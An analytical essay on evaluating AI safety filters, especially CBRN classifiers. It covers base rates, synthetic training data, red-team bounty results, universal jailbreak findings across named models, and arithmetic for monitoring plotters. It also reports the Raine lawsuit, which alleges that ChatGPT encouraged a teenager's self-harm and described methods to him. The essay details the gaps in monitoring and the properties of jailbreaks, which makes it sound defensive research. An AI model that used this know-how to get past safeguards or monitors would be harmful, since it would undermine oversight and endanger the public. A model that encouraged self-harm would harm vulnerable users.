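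If the probe passed every harmful exchange on to the classifier, the base rate in the traffic reaching the classifier would be about 18 times that in all traffic, but still very low. Anthropic's researchers also compared how detectors ranked the same jailbreak attempts, and found that the rankings from a probe and a classifier agreed less than those from two classifiers. They took this as a sign that the probe picks up signals the classifier does not use, which would explain why combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

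Having people review every alarm is hard at these volumes. At two minutes each, the 50,000 daily alarms in the invented case would take more than 1,600 hours a day, or about 200 full-time reviewers. The reviewers would have to stay alert through more than 500 false alarms for each real one. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but he cited studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He took them to indicate that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

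### Why live traffic cannot reveal recall

A company can measure the false-alarm rate of a CBRN filter by running it on live traffic. Nearly all of that traffic is harmless, so the share flagged is almost the same as the false-alarm rate. Measuring precision takes more work. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how people relabel a sample of the content the company has acted on, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. This works when nine removals in ten are correct. In the invented CBRN case, a sample of 1,000 alarms would contain about two real ones, so the estimate would vary widely from one sample to the next.

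Recall is even harder to measure, because the company has to find the harmful exchanges its filter missed. The invented self-harm filter misses 4,000 exchanges a day, so a random sample of a million unflagged exchanges would contain about 40 of them. Reviewers could find them with enough effort, and could reduce that effort by concentrating on texts that scored just below the threshold. The CBRN filter misses five exchanges among nearly 100 million. A sample of a million would have about a 5% chance of including one, and a reviewer would still have to recognise it.

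Companies therefore measure recall on examples they have made or commissioned. In automated tests in 2025, Anthropic found that its model and an improved filter together refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The researchers had kept these attempts out of the training data. This result estimates recall for the kinds of attack in the test, and it applies to real plotters only if they write similar prompts.

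The nuclear classifier shows how little a good test result can establish about live traffic. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that in preliminary tests it caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Anthropic reported an overall accuracy of 96%. If all these figures come from one test, about three-quarters of its prompts must have been harmful, because a filter that misses 5.2% of harmful prompts and makes no other mistakes is 96% accurate only with roughly that mix.

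The test used a little over 300 synthetic prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, so perhaps 75 or 80 were harmless. If an error never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For 75 trials that is 4%, or four million false alarms a day on 100 million exchanges. The real rate is surely much lower, since most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear physics. But the test could not have shown that, and only live use could reveal alarms like those linked to the Middle East.

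### Training on real and on synthetic examples

Rarity affects training as well as testing. Markov and colleagues could overcome it with active learning, in which people use the current model to help choose which texts to label next. To test how much this helped, they first trained a model on 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the model scored 500,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic, and the team labelled about 2,000 of them and retrained it. They chose those 2,000 at random in one version of the experiment and by active learning in the other.

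Undesired content made up 3.4% of the texts selected at random and about 40% of those selected by active learning. Active learning raised the share of every category at least tenfold. The largest increase was for hateful threats, which rose 22-fold from 0.03% to 0.67%. Self-harm rose from 0.09% to 1.85%, or from about five examples to about 110 in 6,000 texts.

The team also measured how much training on real examples helped. It trained models on three datasets, each containing the previous one, and tested them all on OpenAI's live traffic. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

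| Training data | Self-harm | Hateful threats | Very graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.063 | 0.393 | 0.165 |
| The same plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.086 | 0.570 | 0.093 |
| The same plus 60,000 labelled examples from live traffic | 0.621 | 0.851 | 0.443 |

For self-harm, the synthetic examples barely helped, while the real ones raised the score sevenfold. For graphic violence, the synthetic examples made the model worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to synthetic data, because at least some of it was meant to correct the "black women" error and because language models in 2022 produced less convincing text than they do now. Even so, the results are a reason for caution for anyone who has to rely on synthetic examples.

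CBRN filters rely on synthetic text, and Anthropic did not draw on its own users' conversations even for the harmless queries in its 2025 filter. Active learning would find few real attacks. If harmful exchanges are one in a million, a 22-fold improvement in the rate of finding them still leaves reviewers about 45,000 texts to label for each one found. Most of what they found would probably come from people testing the filter. FedScoop reports that Anthropic and the NNSA used synthetic text for the nuclear classifier to protect users' privacy. Synthetic text also lets a developer write examples of a new threat before anyone has attempted it.

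Synthetic data causes problems when it differs from real traffic in ways its makers overlooked. A classifier learns whatever separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, including accidental patterns from how the data was assembled. One of Markov and colleagues' models gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" sign, apparently because many of its hateful examples were short tweets from academic collections. Another tended to treat the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. These examples came from research datasets, some of them written by hand for testing, but a language model that writes thousands of dangerous chemistry questions in a similar style could introduce the same kind of accidental pattern.

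There are partial remedies. Markov and colleagues searched for such traces by deleting words from a training example until its score dropped below 0.8, then checking whether the remaining words were the harmful ones. In about 97% of cases, they were. They also used unlabelled live traffic to train a model to represent public and live texts in similar ways. This raised the self-harm score of the model trained on public examples from 0.063 to 0.281 without any labelled live texts. A CBRN team could try something similar, since it lacks real attacks but has plenty of ordinary conversations. Anthropic's researchers suggested in January 2026 that training data closer to live traffic might produce better classifiers.

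Such data would mostly help reduce false alarms, which are the errors a company can see. When the filter flags harmless users, they complain or reviewers notice, and the company can add their questions to the permitted examples. But if a plotter's questions resemble nothing in the synthetic data, the filter raises no alarm and the company gets no example to learn from.

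## Identifying who will try to get past the filter, and testing against them

Live traffic contains almost no real attempts to defeat a CBRN filter, so a company has to produce its own attempts to find out what the filter would miss. It usually pays people to attack the filter. Their assignments should depend on who the real attackers are likely to be and what they would need from the model.

### Who tries to get past each filter

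Most people who break a platform's rules on hateful or sexual content have lost their temper or don't know the rule, and aren't trying to defeat a filter. If the filter removes their post, they may reword it once and then give up. Spammers and harassment campaigns are a smaller, organised group who watch what a platform removes and adapt. But they need an audience, so they have to get many posts through. Users can report the posts they see, and an evasion that spreads gives the platform examples to learn from. People who trade sexual images of children are an exception, because they hide from everyone but each other. In that respect they resemble the adversaries of a CBRN filter.

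Someone who talks to a chatbot about harming themselves is usually vulnerable rather than hostile. They may still reword a question after a refusal, and a classifier may be unable to tell this from an attack. To find out how a filter handles these conversations, testers have to imitate a distressed person over a long conversation, which is very different from trying to break software.

Very few users want a CBRN weapon, but people with violent plans do use AI models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, cites cases of lone attackers who used models to help plan shootings and bombings, and of terrorist groups that used them in combat and day-to-day operations. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to build a CBRN weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Such a person has time to be patient, and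 needs a way past the filter that keeps working. Patience alone may have been enough with older models. The Next Web reports that, by 2024, OpenAI's internal testing had shown that extended questioning could get ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance.

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic compared the ways an attacker might get this sustained help. It judged the most important to be using a jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search. Jailbreaks like this were already widely known for most models that lacked such classifiers. Anthropic thought an attacker was unlikely to discover a good one alone, because they would have to find it long before the many hobbyists and paid testers who would publish or report it. Buying one on a black market would add a risk of detection. Anthropic also thought an attacker was unlikely to abuse a vetted customer's access or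 steal the model.

If Anthropic is right, someone planning an attack doesn't need the skill to get past the filter. They can copy a jailbreak published by a hobbyist who enjoys breaking models and has no interest in weapons. The red-teamers in the tests below mostly represent the hobbyist.

Anthropic argued that hobbyists have little reason to attack a CBRN filter, because it blocks few topics and people with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption. A filter on sexual content gives many ordinary users a reason to try to get around it. The argument is plausible but incomplete, since people also break filters for prestige or the challenge. Timm and colleagues took many of the jailbreak methods they tested from public forums, chat servers and code repositories, where people share and refine them. They also point out that an attacker who fails against one company's model can try another's,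 and so can choose the one with the weakest filter.

### Averages and worst cases

Average accuracy on a test set estimates how often a filter will err on similar inputs. This estimate is useful for casual violators, who write without studying the filter. If the test set resembles the platform's traffic, a filter that catches 95% of hateful posts in the test will catch roughly 95% on the platform, and each one it misses is one more hateful post among many.

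An attacker who can keep trying will look for inputs that the filter misses. Suppose filter A misses 5% of harmful prompts at random, while filter B misses only 1%, but all of its misses share one style of prompt. On an ordinary test, B looks five times as good. An attacker with 30 questions would need about 20 wordings per question to get past A, or 600 attempts, of which about 570 would raise an alarm. An attacker who has learned the style that defeats B would need only 30 attempts, and none would raise an alarm. If someone publishes that style, everyone who reads about it can get past B.

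The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used averages at first. In its 2024 tests, four models gave harmful answers in 90–100% of cases when researchers repeated the same attack patterns five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. An average is informative when nearly everything gets through, but less so when a filter stops nearly everything, because the remaining fraction of a percent could be noise or a jailbreak that works every time. The institute's red team now also measures how long its experts need to break a model.

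Anthropic still uses fixed test sets, but the results are hard to interpret. Before releasing its 2025 filter, the company applied known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions, producing about 10,000 examples, and the filter blocked 99.7% of them. On a collection of successful attacks from earlier red-teaming, the new filter scored 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for an older one. Yet it was the older filter that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack. Anthropic warned that the new filter, which used smaller classifiers and aimed for fewer false alarms, might be less robust, and its higher score on old attacks does not rule that out.

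A low score can mislead too. The same filter blocked only 64.6% of the questions in WMDP, a public benchmark on hazardous knowledge. Anthropic had not expected it to block them all, because WMDP deliberately leaves out the most dangerous questions.

### What makes a jailbreak universal

Anthropic's researchers defined a universal jailbreak as a prompting method, possibly automated, that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. The definition follows from their three conditions for significant uplift: reliability, coverage of most questions, and detail. If a method works on only one step of making a weapon, the attacker is stuck at the next. A method that gets past the filter is also of little use if it leaves the model able to give only vague or muddled answers.

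Someone who gets a model to write a single slur has a jailbreak, but not a universal one. In his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's red team, similarly distinguished a model that says something toxic once from a "recipe" for consistently getting accurate harmful information. For an ordinary moderation filter, the toxic remark is itself the failure, so counting these remarks measures what the operator cares about.

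Each study has to decide what an attack must achieve to count as universal. These thresholds vary, so the same attack could qualify in one study and not in another. Anthropic's first study required answers to all ten of its questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Timm and colleagues required success on 75% of 72 requests in one domain.

### Anthropic's first two human tests

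For the first test, Anthropic's researchers invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers, to attack a prototype filter on a version of Claude. The researchers gave them ten CBRN questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer. Participants had more help than a real attacker would get, because the researchers explained how the system was built and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had passed and let them try again.

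About 183 people actively took part and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, though nine contained answers to more than six at that standard. When the researchers required the full detail of an unguarded model, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant got answers to more than six across all their reports. One report appeared to succeed completely, but only because a software fault released some text after the classifier had flagged it.

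The paper's headline figure of over 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate centered on 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers calibrated the estimate on participants' own reports of their time, which may have inflated it. The total is also weaker evidence than it appears, because 4,720 hours across 183 people is about 26 hours each, less than anyone needed to complete the later public challenge. Some participants may have stopped too early to find a universal jailbreak.

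The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to have offered it to the public. The same paper reports an increase in refusals of only 0.38% for a later filter, but that filter covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers tested it with automated attacks, not human ones. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack, but the paper does not show that any one filter could do that and also refuse few harmless requests.

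Anthropic then challenged the public to get past an earlier filter than the one it later deployed, using eight questions on chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that 339 people got past the filter on the first question and four did so on all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and each needed at least 33. Participants who had got past the filter on seven questions still needed at least three more hours for the last one. A method that needs so much adjustment for each new question is not fully universal, and the adjustment depended on feedback from an automatic grader that a real attacker wouldn't have.

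This probably explains why two of Anthropic's accounts appear to conflict. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary, reports only one universal jailbreak from the company's programme to break the first-generation filter. Someone can pass the challenge without a universal jailbreak by using different methods for different questions among the eight.

Anthropic also argued that the successful jailbreaks made the model's answers worse. On seven of the eight questions, the passing answers scored between 59% and 75% of the unguarded model's average. On the remaining question they scored slightly higher than the unguarded model, 4.8 points against 4.4. The company acknowledged that the low scores were probably due to participants moving on as soon as an answer passed. The scores therefore don't measure the best answers participants could have obtained, and someone planning an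 attack would have strong reason to keep trying for better ones.

### Counting vulnerabilities per attempt

A test in which nobody succeeds can't show whether one filter is better than another. In January 2026 Anthropic's researchers therefore reported the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per attempt. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

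The paper compared four systems. The oldest had separate classifiers for the user's message and the model's answer. The next had a single "exchange" classifier that read both together. A two-stage version added a classifier that used less compute to screen the traffic first, and the newest used a linear probe for that screening. The last column gives 95% Poisson intervals, the usual way to express the uncertainty in a count of rare events. These intervals are not from the paper.

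| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Newest, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The rates fall from top to bottom, and the paper describes the newest system as the most robust of the four, but one vulnerability is very little evidence. The newest system's interval covers most of the oldest system's, so its true rate could be a small fraction of the oldest system's or about the same.

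Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it helps to compare the rates directly. If the newest and oldest systems were equally easy to break, the newest would still have had at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems about 15% of the time. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the three later systems combined. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and if they were no better than the oldest, a share that low would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The data give some support to the claim that the redesign helped, but they aren't enough to rank the later systems.

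These calculations also ignore differences between the four campaigns. For the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers the old questions and their grading rubrics for practice, and raised the top reward to $35,000. They also paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones. Some of these changes should have made red-teamers more effective, which would make the later systems look worse than they were. The new questions could have been easier or harder. The systems also protected different versions of Claude, though the researchers didn't think this had much effect on the first comparison, at least.

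The amount of work in each attempt also varies. The 198,000 attempts against the newest system took an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds. A red-teamer who uses software to send many small variations will make more attempts per hour, which lowers the success rate per attempt even if the filter is no harder to break.

Hours might be a better measure, but they show no clear trend. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, after 27 hours on average. They found one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the programme found one for the two later systems. Lesser attacks that still counted as high-risk took an average of 33 hours to find in the two-stage system, and the only one in the newest system took 30.

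Participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but according to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. More attempts by similar participants might still have failed where a few people with more skill and better tools succeeded. No similar footnote appears for the newest system, but the paper doesn't include how much effort experts outside the programme put into attacking it.

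A team running an ordinary filter could reduce this kind of uncertainty by collecting a larger sample. Tens of thousands of labelled posts would narrow the confidence interval around the filter's recall, and the next month's posts would probably resemble them. A larger sample of attacks on a CBRN filter narrows the interval only for the attackers who took part.

### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems and found universal jailbreaks in every one whose safeguards it tried to break. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares biological misuse tests on two systems released six months apart. Testers broke one system's safeguards within 10 minutes using a publicly known attack, but needed more than seven hours of expert work and a new attack to break the other's.

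The difference is large, and it matters most for Anthropic's worry that a plotter could borrow someone else's jailbreak. A plotter could have copied the attack on the weaker system from the internet, but not the attack on the stronger one. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop something similar. Seven hours is still much less than the 33 hours or more that the successful participants in Anthropic's challenge needed. The systems and questions differed, but the gap is a reason to interpret any such time in light of the attacker's skill. The institute's measure also doesn't account for whether the model's answers were correct, or usable by a novice.

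Davies said that, on the same model, his team needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributed the difference to companies' investment in a narrow set of topics. This would explain why people can post a toxic answer from a new model within hours of its release while its biology filter holds. The institute also suggests that topics with fewer innocent uses may be easier to defend. A company can block more aggressively when doing so affects fewer harmless users.

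More capable models were not much harder to break, so a company can't expect greater capability in its next model to make the filter unnecessary. In data from a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack.

FAR.AI's July 2026 test applies the same search to several companies' current models. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,500 attacks from 67 known components, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They tried each attack on a few requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. They tried the attacks that worked on at least half of these requests on a larger set, then tried the ones that still worked on all 72 requests in the domain. This procedure leaves the average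 success rate until the end and concentrates testing on the attacks most likely to be universal.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The lower limit of $14,000 comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works in any one of the five domains. None of the 385 chosen attacks that succeeded against Grok 4.5 was universal for biology, though ten had been universal for biology against its predecessor, Grok 4.3.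 This fits the UK institute's finding that companies defend biology best.

Jailbreaks may still exist where this table shows a zero. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The components can form more than 100 million combinations, so up to 300,000 of them could work. The automatic graders also missed about 24% of the successful attacks in a sample that people checked. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they consider more effective against the strongest models but too expensive to run at this scale.

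Franco (2026), in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, tested both models with automated attacks, some of them adaptive, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of three AI models checked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, and most of the attacks that succeeded were adaptive. Franco concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

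This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's clean result for Fable 5, because the two studies measured different things. Franco's overall rates combine ten categories of harm, most of which a CBRN filter doesn't cover, and an attacker can succeed on many separate requests without having one method that works on nearly all of them. FAR.AI looked for such a method in the most heavily defended domains, but with weaker attacks. Neither study shows whether a determined adaptive search would produce a universal CBRN jailbreak for Fable 5. Such a search is at least a realistic threat, since the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026, before the model's release, that it had an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

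The results for OpenAI's recent models follow a similar pattern. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK red team got hacking advice out of the newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5.6 system card that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it fixed the jailbreaks the institute reported. FAR.AI then found no universal jailbreaks in the released model, in cyber or any other domain. The fixes may have worked, or FAR.AI's preset attacks may have been weaker than what the institute's experts could devise. The institute's results are for hacking, and by Davies' figures a biology filter should take longer to break.

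## Working out when a single miss matters

Recall gives every harmful exchange the same weight. This works reasonably well for filtering hateful posts, but it can mislead anyone who wants to know how close a CBRN filter came to failing. A single answer about a restricted chemical and a jailbreak that provides months of reliable advice can each count as one miss in a test report.

### Four kinds of miss

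| What gets through | In ordinary moderation | With CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | A reader sees a slur or a graphic picture | A plotter learns about one step |
| One conversation | A chatbot keeps discussing suicide with a user in distress | A plotter gets help with one stage of the work |
| One person's sustained use | A vulnerable user returns night after night | A plotter gets help with most stages over weeks or months |
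| One published jailbreak | Many users produce forbidden stories or pictures | Any plotter who finds it can get sustained help |

A filter can do well on one row and badly on another. Anthropic considered whether a plotter could ask about seemingly innocent topics and piece the answers together. It thought this was unlikely to work because it had designed its classifiers to block such attempts. A test that grades exchanges one at a time can't check that claim, since each exchange may be allowed on its own.

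Conversely, a monitor that misses most of a plotter's questions can still identify the plotter if it catches one and someone acts on the alarm.

### Harm that adds up and harm that comes from rare events

Most ordinary harm is additive, so the total is roughly a product:

total harm = (number of misses) × (average harm of a miss)

A platform that lets through 10,000 hateful posts in a month instead of 20,000 has roughly halved the harm. Some posts do far more damage than others, often because more people see them. Meta's prevalence measure accounts for this by giving more weight to a post with a million views than to one with ten. With thousands of misses a month, the average harm per miss is fairly stable, so a company can reasonably call a fall in prevalence a success.

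CBRN harm probably has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events cause much of the total. Suppose that 99 attacks in 100 kill five people each and the remaining one kills a million. The average is about 10,000 deaths per attack, and the one large attack accounts for 99.95% of them. Someone who studied 20 of these attacks at random would have an 82% chance of seeing only small ones and concluding that an attack kills five people. There have been only about 20 biological attacks in history, so a mild record is weak evidence that the next one will be mild.

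The figure of a million is invented, and the real distribution is unknown. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could not confidently quantify the expected damage from AI help with CBRN weapons, because no solid real-world statistics exist. The case for treating these filters differently therefore depends on how large one event could be. If very large events are possible, one person who succeeds could do more harm than all the filter's other misses combined. But that person has to finish the weapon, and one answer is rarely enough for that.

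### How many questions a plot needs

Anthropic based its assumption of dozens of questions over weeks or months on a threat model it developed with help from outside experts, including the consultancy Deloitte and SecureBio. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024) assumed at least hundreds of questions and possibly thousands. It describes a small team without top expertise that gets stuck while making a weapon and turns to a model for many hours' worth of advice that human experts would refuse to give. A model is unlikely to give a useful answer to a question as broad as how to build a weapon, so the team would have to keep asking. Ryan Greenblatt, the main author, noted that he is not a biosecurity expert and that the number depends on which steps are hard.

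A need for many questions gives the company many chances to notice. If monitoring catches each question with probability *d*, and each catch is independent of the others, the chance of catching someone at least once in *n* questions is:

chance of catching the plotter = 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

Greenblatt imagined a separate service for biology questions, where the company can afford to have experts read the most suspicious 0.1% of traffic. For simplicity, he supposed that a plot takes 100 questions and that each question from a competent plotter has only a 5% chance of landing in that 0.1%. The chance that experts read none of the 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the company catches 99.4% of plotters before they finish. The monitor's recall on individual questions, the usual measure, is only 5%, which would be far too low for a filter for hateful posts.

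The result depends heavily on the number of questions.

| Questions needed | Chance of catching the plotter at 5% per question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

If "dozens" means three dozen, the same monitor catches only 84% of plotters. To catch 99.4% again, it would have to catch about 13% of questions instead of 5%. What a company should demand of its monitoring therefore depends on whether it accepts Anthropic's assumption or Greenblatt's. Greenblatt proposed a direct test in which a red team that includes biology experts would try to ask perhaps 50 varied questions about bioterrorism. The monitoring would pass only if it was very likely to catch the team.

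Even a 99.4% chance of stopping each plotter may not be enough if many people try. With 200 plotters, about 1.2 would get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 70%. Greenblatt raised this objection and replied that the company would notice the problem in advance. He suggested requiring the company to close the service or substantially improve its monitoring if the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models.

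The arithmetic supports him if misses are independent. If the 200 plotters all work at the same pace, the monitor will have caught about 80 of them by the tenth question. If the company then doubles detection to 10% per question, the expected number of successes among the remaining 120 falls to about 0.01.

The formula counts people, but a monitor tracks accounts, so a plotter who can open a new account after each ban loses only a little time when the monitor catches a question. Greenblatt's plan therefore requires users of the biology service to prove their identity, for example with a passport.

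### Misses that repeat

Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation. If the misses of the hypothetical CBRN filter with 95% recall were independent, someone who asked ten harmful questions would avoid triggering an alarm only about once in ten trillion attempts. That figure isn't credible, because whatever hides the first question from a classifier will often hide the second as well.

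A simple correction is to suppose that a plotter holds a working universal jailbreak with probability *u*, and that it defeats both the model's refusals and the monitoring on every question. Any other plotter has to rely on luck:

chance of success = *u* + (1 − *u*) × (1 − *d*)^*n*

With 5% detection over 100 questions, a *u* of 1% raises the chance of success from 0.6% to 1.6%. The table gives the chance of success over 100 questions for other values.

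| Detection per question | No universal jailbreak | *u* = 0.1% | *u* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 14.1% |
| 5% | 0.59% | 0.69% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.003% | 0.10% | 1.0% |

When detection is poor, the jailbreak hardly matters, because so many plotters get through by luck. At 10% detection, almost all the plotters who succeed do so by using the jailbreak, and reducing random misses further achieves almost nothing. A company at this point should spend its effort on finding repeatable misses.

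Greenblatt's reply about the 200 plotters also fails here, because his rule takes effect only after an alarm, and a plotter whose jailbreak defeats the monitoring never triggers one. He recognised this weakness and hoped that a varied set of monitoring models would be hard to defeat all at once, especially for someone who risks a ban with each attempt.

The risk also depends on whether plotters find jailbreaks separately or share one. If each of the 200 has a separate 1% chance of holding a jailbreak, about three succeed on average, and the chance of at least one success is 96%. If instead there is a 1% chance that someone publishes a jailbreak and all 200 use it, the average is still about three, but the chance of at least one success is only 70%, and there is a 1% chance that all 200 succeed. If a single success is a catastrophe, separate private jailbreaks look worse on these numbers.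 In practice, *u* would differ between the two cases, because a plotter is much more likely to come across a public jailbreak than to find or buy a private one.

Anthropic expected in 2025 that a highly effective public jailbreak for its protected models would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. This is reassuring if a plotter needs to ask, try something in the laboratory and ask again over several months, because the help keeps disappearing. It is much less reassuring if the plotter can prepare the questions, wait for a day when a jailbreak is available and save the answers. If one day in ten were like this, at random, someone who waited a month would have a 96% chance of at least one such day. The days would probably come in runs, which lowers the chance, but waiting would still improve the plotter's odds.

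A jailbreak that gets past the filter may also leave the model too impaired to help. Anthropic tested one such jailbreak in a trial with 24 people who had a scientific or technical background but no experience in biology. They spent up to 16 hours writing a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group of eight had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a protected model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both.

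Participants used a jailbreak to get virology answers out of the protected model, so the filter failed if judged by single answers. But the jailbreak gave them no detectable uplift. Each group had only eight participants, and technical trouble with the tool may have held the jailbreak group back, though Anthropic gave that group an extra day to compensate. Anthropic also warned that other jailbreaks may not degrade a model's answers as much.

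### Plots that need little advice

All of this assumes that a plot needs sustained help. Anthropic acknowledged that a non-expert might quickly get a good plan and then carry it out over weeks without the model, and it had no confident view on how likely this was. It set such cases aside because someone with months to spend would gain much more from continuing advice. It conceded that its protection is lower where a little guidance is enough, though its classifiers are also meant to block those answers.

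Greenblatt discussed the same possibility in a footnote, with a range of 1 to 30 questions. A model might supply a few very good high-level ideas, or act as a much better search engine that points to the right source. He doubted that this would help much with bioterrorism but called it a possible "crux", meaning that the wider disagreement may depend on it. If one to ten questions are enough, a monitor with a 5% chance of catching each question catches between 5% and 40% of plotters. The filter would then have to stop nearly every dangerous answer before the user sees it, and Greenblatt's case for tolerating unreliable models would fail.

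The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives some support to the view that a few answers are not enough, since novices struggled with laboratory work even with eight weeks of access to unfiltered models. The trial did not test whether a good idea at the planning stage would help someone who already had laboratory skills. Such a person might need very little advice, but most of the threat models concern novices.

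A single answer can also matter because nobody can take it back. A company can fix a jailbreak and close an account, but the user keeps the text and can pass it on. If the answer contains a short, reusable piece of information that was previously hard to find, one exchange could help people who never used the model. This is less of a worry for a long procedure with many places to go wrong, because each new reader would run into problems that the saved text doesn't address. A company might therefore reasonably set a much lower threshold for a few topics than for the rest of its CBRN filter.

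### Cybercrime as a case in between

Computer crime falls between the two patterns. Greenblatt pointed out that thousands or tens of thousands of people already earn a living as hackers. Unless models become massively superhuman at hacking, they cause harm mainly by making this labour cheaper. He suggested that a company aiming to keep the damage below $100 million might only have to limit the number of cybercrime questions that get through to 100,000. A few hundred questions about biological weapons could be too many.

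Greenblatt's figures imply about $1,000 of damage per cybercrime question. This treats damage as additive, so stopping half the questions prevents about half the damage, and no single user decides the outcome. Greenblatt proposed that, where a company can't check who its users are, it could estimate how many cybercrime questions it has answered, guess at the total damage, and bring in stricter measures if that total became too high. A running total would not help against biological weapons, because the estimate could stay at zero until the attack.

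The comparison holds only while his condition does. Cybercrime also has rare cases, such as self-spreading malicious code or an attack on a hospital network, that can do far more damage than an ordinary theft. The more a model can do without a skilled hacker, the fewer questions a user would need to ask to cause that much damage. A limit of 100,000 would then be much too loose, so a company would have to revisit it with each new model.

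### When an ordinary miss is fatal

The death of Adam Raine is a strong reason to doubt the impression given so far that ordinary moderation is a matter of averages. Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon discussing suicidal thoughts with it. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

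The parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son detailed information about methods and encouraged him. Fortune (2025) summarised the complaint as alleging that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. According to figures in the complaint, quoted by Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's own moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

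If these figures are right, the classifier flagged him hundreds of times, and the failure came after detection. Greenblatt's scheme needs only one alarm to identify a plotter. Even a reviewer who read only messages scored above 90% would have had 23 from this one account. The parents also say that OpenAI's moderation system gave the last image their son sent a self-harm score of 0%, as Courthouse News reported, despite months of earlier conversations about self-harm. In that case, the classifier itself missed. Someone who had read the earlier messages would probably have understood the image, but a classifier that scores each item separately can't use that history.

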